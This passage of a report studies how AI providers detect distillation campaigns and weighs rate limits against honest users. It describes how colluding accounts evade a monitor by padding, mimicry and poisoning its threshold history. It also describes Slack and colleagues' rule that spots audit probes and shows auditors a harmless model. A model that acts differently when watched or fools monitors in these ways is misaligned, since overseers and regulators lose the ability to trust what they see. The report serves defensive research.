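The third step determines whether the monitor can still detect colluding accounts when the attacker pads every one of them with natural prompts. Suppose a deviation has only two numbers, for mathematics and chemistry, and two colluding accounts have deviations of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The simplest measure of their similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 9 − 1 = 8. If ordinary chat replaces half of their queries, the deviations shrink to (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), and the similarity falls to 2. An honest student who asks only about chemistry might have a deviation of (0, 6), whose product with itself is 36. A search that weighs accounts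 by the size of their deviations will tend to pick the student rather than the colluding accounts.

Khilar's remedy, called hollowed selection, ignores each account's similarity to itself and divides every other similarity by the lengths of the two deviations:

R(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (‖yₐ‖ × ‖y_b‖), with R(a, a) = 0.

Here yₐ and y_b are the deviations of accounts a and b, minus the average deviation for the week. In the example, the similarity of the colluding accounts is 8/10 = 0.8 without padding and 2/2.5 = 0.8 with it. Padding shortens the deviations but doesn't change their directions.

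The monitor finds the group by giving each account a weight w, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It chooses the weights that maximize the sum of wₐ × w_b × R(a, b) over all pairs, and the accounts with large weights form the suspected group. Many moderate similarities can add up to a strong signal. If 50 accounts all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, equal weights give a sum of 49 × 0.5 = 24.5, while ten accounts with a similarity of 0.9 reach only 9 × 0.9 = 8.1.

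### The most distinctive group of ordinary users

The same sum is 59 × 0.6 = 35.4 for a class of 60 students whose homework gives them a similarity of 0.6, so the monitor would pick the class and overlook the 50 colluding accounts. Ordinary users also coordinate when, for example, they follow the news, share templates or run the same company's scripts from several accounts. This creates what Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier, the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users exceeds in only 1% of weeks. A campaign triggers an alarm only if its score is higher.

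Khilar acknowledges that this is close to restating what a threshold is, but it means a provider can measure the barrier on ordinary traffic without any examples of attacks. The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared the largest possible sum in real weeks with the sum after shuffling queries among accounts. During the weeks used for development, the real sum was only 1.14 times as large, so ordinary accounts were barely more coordinated than they would be by chance. In later weeks of the same log, it was 2.22 times as large.

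Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like a campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and the monitor detects the campaign with probability d. Because the two behave identically, the monitor also flags the honest group with probability d. This alone causes false alarms in π × d of ordinary weeks. If the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of α, d can be at most α/π. For example, with a tolerance of 1% and an honest group that appears in one week out of five, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most 5% of weeks.

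A relay could come close to this case, since its accounts send what real users send. But one relay account may switch between many people's conversations, which a real user's account wouldn't do. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls this the most important missing experiment.

Watching for longer helps detect a campaign that differs even slightly from every honest group, although the attacker keeps collecting answers in the meantime. If the weeks are independent and each contributes an average amount of evidence D, the best possible test with a false-alarm rate of α needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks. When α is 1%, that is about five weeks if D is 1 and 18 weeks if mimicry has reduced D to 0.25.

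### How much the monitor caught

Khilar designed the monitor on data from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks. An alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm on the same accounts without the campaign. The table compares hollowed selection with plain selection, which weighs accounts by size, and with multi-outlier selection, which scores up to 20 groups instead of one.

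| What the colluding accounts sent | Plain selection | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half mathematics problems, half real chat prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real chat prompts chosen to favour mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real chat prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

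In repeated runs, hollowed selection caught between 50% and 57% of the padded campaigns. It caught 89% with a different program for converting text to vectors, and 96% when the monitor examined each week's whole population instead of a sample. False alarms stayed below 2% in all these tests.

The frozen test covered only mathematics. In the development weeks, plain selection caught 62% of campaigns with generated programming tasks but only 1% of those with a broad mixture of instructions. A campaign like the one Google reported, with questions on many subjects, might therefore go undetected unless its shared instruction made it recognizable. Khilar found that mathematics problems behind a fixed template were caught in 94% of weeks, which fits the suggestion that Alibaba's prompt exposed its accounts.

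An attacker can also try to control which accounts the monitor finds. In one simulation, the attacker gave the most distinctive queries to five of 50 accounts. Plain selection flagged those five and missed the other 45, so banning the flagged accounts would have barely affected the campaign. Hollowed selection flagged about half of the 45, because it ignores how far each account deviates.

This test differs most from a real service in its share of attackers. Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each test population, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. Khilar studied smaller shares by pooling accounts from different weeks into larger populations and keeping the campaign at 50 accounts. The thresholds here come from the test data, which a real provider could not use, so the figures show how well the methods could do with perfect calibration.

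| Accounts | Colluding share | Plain selection | Multi-outlier selection | Multi-outlier selection, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

When Khilar gave the monitor the list of 50 colluding accounts, they scored above the threshold as a group at every population size. Plain selection failed because it picked the wrong accounts. Multi-outlier selection usually found the right ones, but with thresholds a provider could set in practice, its false-alarm rate was at least 5% instead of 1%. Khilar found no usable detector when attackers held 2.5% of accounts or fewer, and real services would almost always be in that range. The pooled populations probably also make the problem look easier than it is, because accounts from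 different weeks don't share the same news or deadlines.

The method looks more promising when a provider has already identified some of the colluding accounts. When other evidence had identified 30% of them, adding the accounts most similar to those raised the total to between 96% and 100%, again with ideal thresholds and a known number of attackers. A provider that caught part of a network through shared payment cards could use the queries to look for the rest.

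### What an undetected campaign learned

Evading the monitor helps an attacker only if the answers are still useful. Khilar therefore trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained over its initial score of 3.5% on a set of school mathematics problems.

| Queries | Mathematics only | Half mathematics, half chat |
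|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 |

The chat prompts did not improve the model's mathematics, so a campaign padded with them produced about the same improvement as an unpadded one with half as many queries.

Two campaigns that evaded every detector did worse. Real chat prompts chosen to favour mathematics yielded 2.2 points from 3,000 queries. For the other campaign, a language model rewrote mathematics problems in the style of real users, and Khilar then selected a mixture that closely resembled genuine prompts. This mixture yielded 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from plain mathematics problems, the highest share of any undetected campaign. The supply of convincing prompts limited the gain, since only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as a real user's.

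Khilar also calculated how much an attacker could hide in theory. About 1.5% of ordinary queries in the log were mathematical, so the 19,680 queries that the colluding accounts sent in twelve weeks would normally include roughly 290. If the provider knew which accounts to watch, the attacker could add only about 51 more mathematical queries before the best possible test would be expected to catch them. The number an attacker can add grows with the square root of the total number of queries, so quadrupling the traffic only doubles it. A provider that doesn't know which accounts to watch can't enforce a limit this strict.

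The 42% figure is uncertain because it comes from one small model, one benchmark and two training runs. The test had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from data sets and old chat logs instead of a live model. The program that rewrote the prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters, and current models can probably imitate users much better.

Mimicry also did not reduce the copier's gains when its model already had most of the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900, presumably because it only had to learn the expected form of the answers. Padding made no measurable difference to its gain. The same may be true for a laboratory that uses distillation to refine an already capable model.

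Quick detection doesn't prevent all of the copying either. Hollowed selection typically caught the plain campaign in its first week. By then the attacker had about 1,640 answers, enough for a gain of 8.8 points, which is more than half the gain 10,000 answers would have given.

### Evaluation runs and contaminated history

The monitor also flags people who are testing a model. When ten honest accounts sent questions from a standard mathematics test, hollowed selection raised the alarm in every week of the frozen evaluation. With three accounts, hollowed selection raised it in 34% of weeks and plain selection in 88%. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their purpose. Detection does not depend on the queries being synthetic. In the development weeks, plain selection caught campaigns 94% of the time when people had written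 the questions and 79% of the time when the questions were generated. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a reason for human review.

A patient attacker can make the monitor classify the campaign as normal. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily during the eight weeks before the test. Its queries entered the record of ordinary traffic, and its high scores entered the history used to set the threshold. The table shows how often each method then caught the campaign at full size.

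| Method | Campaign starts suddenly | Campaign grows over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain selection | 80% | 2% |
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 89% | 0% |

A longer history doesn't solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100 past weeks, the threshold is close to the highest past score, so one or two contaminated weeks can raise it. The delay hinders the attacker relatively little, because a campaign that grows steadily from zero still sends about half as much over the eight weeks as it would at full volume.

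Liu and colleagues' MMD detector had a similar weakness, and their advice to control what enters the reference data applies here. Khilar suggests keeping frozen copies of the reference data and threshold history alongside the current ones, and checking how the thresholds drift. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% because ordinary traffic had changed.

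### Throttling at random times

Khilar proposes slowing a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching other accounts that ask about similar things. If those accounts become busier whenever the group is slowed, the work is probably moving from the group to them. The weeks are chosen at random because an attacker can influence the provider's past data but not which weeks it will pick.

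Suppose the provider does this for four weeks, and the other accounts send these numbers of queries:

| Week | Suspected group | Queries from the other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full speed | 1,000 |
| 2 | Slowed | 1,400 |
| 3 | Slowed | 1,500 |
| 4 | Full speed | 900 |

The other accounts average 1,450 queries in the slowed weeks and 950 in the rest, a difference of 500. Of the 14 possible schedules with at least one week of each kind, only this one gives a difference that large. If the other accounts had nothing to do with the group, the provider would have had a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, of drawing this schedule. With twelve weeks there are 4,094 schedules, so the evidence can be far stronger. The calculation needs no assumptions about ordinary traffic, and a campaign that contaminated the history in advance can't bias it.

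In simulations with twelve weekly periods, the test gave one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. When the suspected group contained about half the colluding accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to the other half. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their throughput, so the rate limiter still slowed them.

But honest teams also move work between accounts. When 20 honest accounts shared a queue of tasks and the provider slowed half of the accounts, the test flagged them in 82% to 98% of runs. Suspected groups also include accounts that have no part in the attack. Khilar estimates that a provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

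The test is also slow compared with the campaigns it would have to catch. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July, so in twelve weeks they would have completed nearly 140 million of their 151 million exchanges. Periods of a day or an hour might suit a campaign that switches accounts automatically, but Khilar tested only weekly periods.

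## Legitimate users who send the same queries, and whether slowing them is justified

The case for slowing accounts that send near-boundary, systematically varied or synthetic queries rests on five premises:

1. These queries teach an attacker more than other queries do. That is true of simple models that return only labels, but much less so of large models or detailed answers.
2. Ordinary users seldom send them.
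3. A provider can recognise them. Detectors catch crude attacks well but often miss diluted attacks and those spread over many accounts.
4. An attacker who avoids them pays much more. The extra cost runs from almost nothing, for a copier with suitable real data, to ten times as many queries or more.
5. Slowing these accounts prevents more harm than it does to people slowed by mistake.

Most tests of detectors simulate honest users by drawing inputs at random from a standard collection, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users send such queries. Some real customers deliberately vary an input to find out what a decision depends on. The table uses invented shares to show how the example limiter, which deducts 1 + 9s tokens per query, would treat some of these customers.

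| Account | Near-boundary | Near-copies | Off-distribution | Suspicion s | Queries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.02 | 85 |
| Auditor who sends matched pairs | 8% | 50% | 2% | 0.11 | 50 |
| Broker with a "what if" calculator | 60% | 75% | 2% | 0.73 | 13 |
| Developer who reruns a test suite | 30% | 95% | 20% | 0.79 | 12 |
| Analyst with an explanation tool | 20% | 95% | 80% | 0.96 | 10 |
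| Someone mapping the boundary | 60% | 70% | 17% | 0.80 | 12 |

### Borrowers who ask what would change the decision

Suppose the lender declines an applicant with an income of 58 and a debt of 20, and the applicant tries slightly different figures to find out what would change the decision. These are the same four queries an attacker sends in the evasion attack on the loan model. Unlike the attacker, the honest applicant then actually pays off 2 of the debt, but the lender can't tell this from the queries.

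A single applicant sends too few queries to trigger a limiter, but a broker whose website lets thousands of customers try out different figures sends all their queries under one key. The example limiter would cut that broker to 13 queries an hour.

The lender could make these experiments unnecessary by telling applicants what to change. This advice is called recourse, and it is often given as a counterfactual explanation, a similar input that would have received the other answer. For this applicant, the nearest such input has an income of 58.4 and a debt of 19.2.

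That answer reveals far more than an approval or refusal does. It gives a point on the decision boundary, and the step that leads to it ($400 more income and $800 less debt) is at right angles to the boundary. Together, the point and the direction give the whole line, income = 20 + 2 × debt, so a single explanation is enough to copy the lender's decision rule.

Real models are more complicated, but Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used such explanations to make accurate copies of models trained on real data sets, even with few queries. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) describes one way to exploit these explanations when the boundary is curved. If the nearest input with a different answer is at distance r, every input inside a ball of radius r around the original gets the same answer. An attacker can gradually fill the input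 space with such balls.

Under this method, queries far from the boundary can be more useful to the attacker. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 is 8.9 from the boundary, while one with an income of 58 and the same debt is 0.9 away, so an explanation for the first reveals the decision for every point in a circle ten times as wide. A limiter that slowed near-boundary queries would miss this attack and slow the borrowers instead. The lender would do better to explain only decisions on applications it has verified, since the attacker would then need real borrowers.

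### Fairness audits

Suppose the lender's form also asks for the applicant's sex. An auditor can test for discrimination by sending pairs of applications that differ only in that answer, so half of the queries are near-copies. An efficient auditor also has reason to choose borderline applicants, because someone with a high income and no debt will probably get the loan whatever their sex, even from a biased model.

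Some auditors go further and use the same methods as copiers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method called BAFA for measuring how much better a model works for one social group than for another. For a hate speech classifier, the measure is the chance that the model ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. If that chance is 90% for comments about one group and 76% for comments about another, the gap is 0.14. BAFA estimates the gap as follows:

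1. The auditor queries a small, balanced set of comments from a large labelled collection.
2. BAFA trains two stand-in models that both reproduce the answers received so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The auditor queries the comments on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and BAFA trains both again.
4. The process stops when the two gaps are close enough together.

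Copiers who query the points where their current copy is least certain follow almost the same procedure. The table compares the average number of queries Hartmann and colleagues needed with the number needed under random sampling that balanced the groups.

| Model | Permitted error in the gap | BAFA | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
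| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving is also the least certain. The 95% interval for random sampling in the first row runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, and Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made the hate speech classifier biased. But the method clearly helps when the auditor needs a precise answer.

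The stand-in models don't have to be good copies for the audit to work. They begin to mimic the audited model reliably after roughly 500 to 750 queries, so an auditor who kept querying a little longer would have something close to a copy of its scores.

Hartmann and colleagues list rate limits, query costs and data protection law among the reasons thorough audits are often impractical. But a slowdown need not stop an efficient audit. At the prober's 12 queries an hour, the 144 queries would take 12 hours. Random sampling at the typical firm's 85 an hour would take about 70 hours. A ban would stop both kinds of audit. The delay matters more to auditors who repeat their tests whenever the provider changes the model.

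### Explanation tools

LIME and SHAP are two widely used programs for explaining a classifier's individual decisions. They need only query access. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, has the model label them, and fits a simple model g to the answers by keeping this sum small:

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's answer for the altered copy x′, and the weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original. Another term keeps g simple enough to read. For the applicant at 58 and 20, the result would be roughly the slopes the evasion attacker found, 2.5 points of confidence per $1,000 of income and 5 per $1,000 of debt.

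SHAP instead picks some features at random and replaces their values with typical ones from other records, which can create combinations that no real person has.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a provider can tell these probes from real data, and what a dishonest provider could do with that ability. They imagined a company that wants to use a racist or sexist model and has to let a regulator examine it. The company trains a detector on real records and altered copies of them. It then wraps the model in a rule:

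- If the detector considers an input real, the biased model answers.
- Otherwise, a harmless model answers.

The biased model in each test used only race or gender. The detector was a random forest, a standard classifier that takes a vote among decision trees (here 100). The attack worked on a record if the explanation tool ranked a harmless feature as the most important.

| Data | Attack worked on LIME | Attack worked on SHAP | Real records that still got the biased answer, LIME version | Same, SHAP version |
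|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities and their crime rates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The last column also gives a minimum false-alarm rate for the SHAP detector. A real record can get a different answer only if the detector mistakes it for a probe, so the detector misclassified at least 9%, 25% and 20% of real records respectively. LIME's probes are much easier to recognise because they have random noise in every feature. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the comparison and again found them clearly distinguishable from real data.

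The detector's accuracy also affected the two tools differently. Slack and colleagues measured it by the F1 score, which combines the share of probes the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector.

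These results support the premise that a provider can recognise synthetic probes. Better recognition also makes it easier to treat auditors differently from customers, which a provider might do without intending any deception. Adaptive misinformation, the defence that alters only the answers to off-distribution queries, has the same structure as Slack and colleagues' rule. A lender that adopted it to hinder copying would also give false explanations to anyone using LIME. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) mentions fear of model extraction as a possible motive for such behaviour.

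That paper also offers algorithms that defend explanation tools and can expose a model that behaves differently when someone probes it. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its probes are more realistic. The defence needs many paid queries and realistic samples, which can be expensive to collect. An auditor who wants to see how the model normally behaves therefore has to make the probes look like ordinary traffic, as an attacker does.

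### Developers and safety researchers

Software developers often keep a set of test cases and run it after every change. With 500 cases and 20 runs a day, a developer sends 10,000 queries, of which at least 9,500 are exact repeats. Good test cases also include extreme and borderline values. One of the first cases a tester would try is an applicant with no income and no debt, which was also one of the three queries used to copy the loan model at the start. At 12 queries an hour, running all 500 cases once would take 42 hours. Language models have similar problems. Khilar's monitor flagged ten honest accounts running a mathematics test as often as it flagged copying.

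Safety researchers look even more like attackers, because they try to make a model misbehave. Someone studying how well a chatbot refuses dangerous requests will reword a refused request again and again. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting that the generator reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on the artist's payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

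Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers delay their work, share results only with personal contacts, or study milder problems than they otherwise would. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do such research. It may understate the effect because it leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether.

There is some evidence that a defence can avoid flagging legitimate users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tested a defence for language models that reacts when a session's suspicion score reaches 0.6. The most suspicious of its simulated honest users asked definition questions in quick succession, like a student preparing for an exam. In 95% of cases their scores stayed at or below 0.57, and none of them triggered the defence. The margin is narrow, though, and a student's questions are much closer to ordinary traffic than a test suite or a run of LIME.

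Most users may therefore seldom send suspicious queries, but a minority sends them all the time. Suppose one account in 200 belongs to a developer, auditor or researcher of this kind, and the detector flags 90% of them, the same share as for attackers. They alone would add 0.45 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. A provider couldn't remove these false alarms by raising the threshold without also missing attackers, who score about the same.

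### How many flagged accounts are honest

Take again a service with 100,000 accounts and a detector that flags 90% of attackers' accounts, but suppose that only 50 accounts belong to attackers. The number of honest accounts it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
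| 0.1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.045% | 45 | about 45 | 50% |

If one account in 200 looked like an attacker's, as above, the detector would flag about 450 honest accounts, or ten for every attacker, even if it made no other mistakes.

During a large campaign, attackers can make up most of the flagged accounts. If they held 5,000 of the 100,000 accounts, the same detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 4,500 of their accounts and 950 honest ones. But attackers who open that many accounts usually do so to keep each one inconspicuous. If this cut the detection rate to 9%, as in the earlier example of an attack split over 100 accounts, the detector would flag 450 attacker accounts and still flag 950 honest ones.

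### When slowing is worth it

Let π be the share of accounts that belong to attackers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let B be the harm that a response prevents for each attacking account it hits, and C the harm it does to each honest account it hits. The response does more good than harm if

π × d × B > (1 − π) × f × C,

or equivalently

B / C > (1 − π) × f / (π × d).

With 50 attackers and a false-alarm rate of 1%, acting against an attacker's account has to prevent about 22 times as much harm as the same action does to an honest account. At a rate of 0.1%, it has to prevent about 2.2 times as much.

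B and C both grow with the severity of the response, but at different rates. An attacker who wants as many answers as possible uses the whole allowance, so halving it halves the number of answers the attacker gets. Most honest people use only a small part of their allowance and wouldn't notice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attacking account sending 100 queries an hour does $1,000 of harm a month. Of the honest accounts the detector flags, 2% need more than 50 queries an hour, another 8% need between 12 and 50, and the rest need fewer than 12. An honest customer who can't get enough answers loses $500 a month.

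| Response | Harm prevented | Honest accounts hurt at 1% | Net benefit at 1% | Honest accounts hurt at 0.1% | Net benefit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 50 an hour | $22,500 | 20 | $12,500 | 2 | $21,500 |
| Slow to 12 an hour | $39,600 | 100 | −$10,400 | 10 | $34,600 |
| Ban | $45,000 | 1,000 | −$455,000 | 100 | −$5,000 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only the mild slowdown is worth it. At 0.1%, the severe slowdown becomes the best choice, but a ban still does more harm than good. A ban gains little over the severe slowdown, which already removes 88% of the attacker's answers, and it harms every honest user it hits.

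This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that flagged honest accounts need few queries. Developers with test suites and analysts with explanation tools send unusually many queries and are also unusually likely to be flagged. If 30% of flagged honest accounts needed more than 50 queries an hour, then at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the mild slowdown would cost honest customers $150,000 and prevent $22,500 of harm.

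The calculation also assumes that attackers accept the slowdown. If they can restore their speed by opening one more account for each slowed one, the mild slowdown prevents no copying. The attackers spend $225 on new accounts at $5 each, while honest customers still lose $10,000. Slowing suspicious accounts is therefore hard to justify unless new accounts are expensive or the provider can link them to the old ones.

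### Whose harm counts

The value of B is disputed. Anthropic argues that the harm goes beyond its own losses, because companies have released distilled models without equally strong safeguards, which people could use to cause serious harm in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that is right, the harm from a single successful campaign could outweigh a great deal of inconvenience to honest customers. But this argument concerns large language models, and it does little to justify slowing someone who queries a loan classifier.

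In a commentary, LawAI, an institute for legal research on AI, disputes the common description of distillation as theft. It considers trade secret claims very unlikely to succeed under current US law, at least for the attacks AI companies have described. Copiers often break a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would leave the word with no clear limit. LawAI takes false identities and other ways around access limits more seriously. This distinction is a reason not to base rate limits on query content alone, since an auditor with a real name and a distiller with a false one may send similar queries.

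The provider gains if a competitor fails to copy its model, while a wrongly slowed customer suffers most of the harm from a false alarm. This could lead a provider to accept too many false alarms, especially for auditors, whose findings may embarrass it. However, 许 reports Anthropic as saying that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

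### Further signals

A provider can slow fewer honest users by requiring a second sign of an attack. Suppose a second test also flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest accounts, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 45 attackers and 1,000 honest accounts that the first test flagged, the second would flag about 40 attackers and 10 honest accounts, so four out of five accounts flagged by both tests would be attackers.

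The two tests' errors are related if both look at the content of queries. A run of LIME produces both near-copies and off-distribution inputs, so a test for each will tend to wrongly flag the same honest user. If half of the 1,000 honest accounts were look-alikes and the second test flagged 90% of those, about 455 honest accounts would remain flagged instead of 10.

A second signal is much more useful if it comes from a source other than the queries, such as payment records or internet addresses. In some of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, other companies confirmed seeing the same people on their own platforms. Such evidence helps most against attackers who hide their identity, but it can also count against honest researchers who hide theirs so that a provider can't give them special treatment.

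### Notice and appeal

Telling customers that the provider has slowed them, and letting them object, would help with the remaining mistakes. Longpre and colleagues examined seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing their rules against them. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Telling users is even more important for a slowdown than for a suspension, because users notice a suspension immediately but may blame a slow response on a busy server.

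Appeals take staff time. If all 1,000 honest accounts in the example appealed every month and each case took half an hour, the provider would need about three full-time reviewers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviews would take 50 hours a month. Attackers can also appeal, and some will have a plausible story.

The two measures work best when the slowdown is mild, because a developer who still gets half the usual number of answers can wait a few days for a decision.

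### Exemptions for researchers

Another remedy is to exempt people who can show that they are doing research, but attackers apply too. Anthropic said in February 2026 that attackers had most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three.

An exemption also makes a fraudulent account more valuable to an attacker. If suspicious accounts may send 12 queries an hour and exempt ones 100, one exempt account can send as many queries as about eight suspicious ones. As exemptions become more valuable to attackers, providers have to demand more proof from all applicants, including honest ones. Independent researchers and people outside well-known institutions find that proof hardest to supply.

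The provider could instead exempt each project up to a fixed number of queries. A cap of 10,000 would be enough for any of the audits Hartmann and colleagues tested, while a distiller would need 1,600 approved projects to collect 16 million exchanges. The cap would protect small classifiers much less, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied some of them with 48 to 1,001 queries, about as many as an audit takes.

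### Protected access

Company programmes that give researchers access already exist, but Longpre and colleagues consider them inadequate. Applicants often hear nothing if the company rejects them, and personal contacts seem to improve their chances. They propose that companies make two commitments instead:

- A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits by the company if they act in good faith, report the flaws they find and respect other users' privacy. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith.
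- A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The company could not restrict research because it conflicts with the company's interests, and it would have to restore accounts that it had penalised wrongly.

Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance for the technical safe harbour. Each organisation would have its own keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to share control over access could instead offer independent review after a suspension.

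The proposal deals mainly with suspensions, but its promise not to penalise researchers would make little sense if a provider could slow their accounts until the work became impossible. The proposal would also suit a rate limiter, because the provider could use the organisation's keys to know which strange queries to expect and set a generous total for each organisation. Longpre and colleagues warn that the scheme would have limited use if companies accepted only a few partners or left out critical ones. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope remained partly unclear.

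Registered access can't replace unannounced audits, because a provider that knows which keys belong to auditors can show them a better model than its customers get, even without Slack and colleagues' detector. An auditor can check for this by sending the same inputs through a registered account and an ordinary one and comparing the answers. With 100 inputs, the check takes about an hour at the typical firm's rate and eight hours at the prober's. It remains possible if the limiter only slows suspicious accounts, but not if it bans them or alters their answers.
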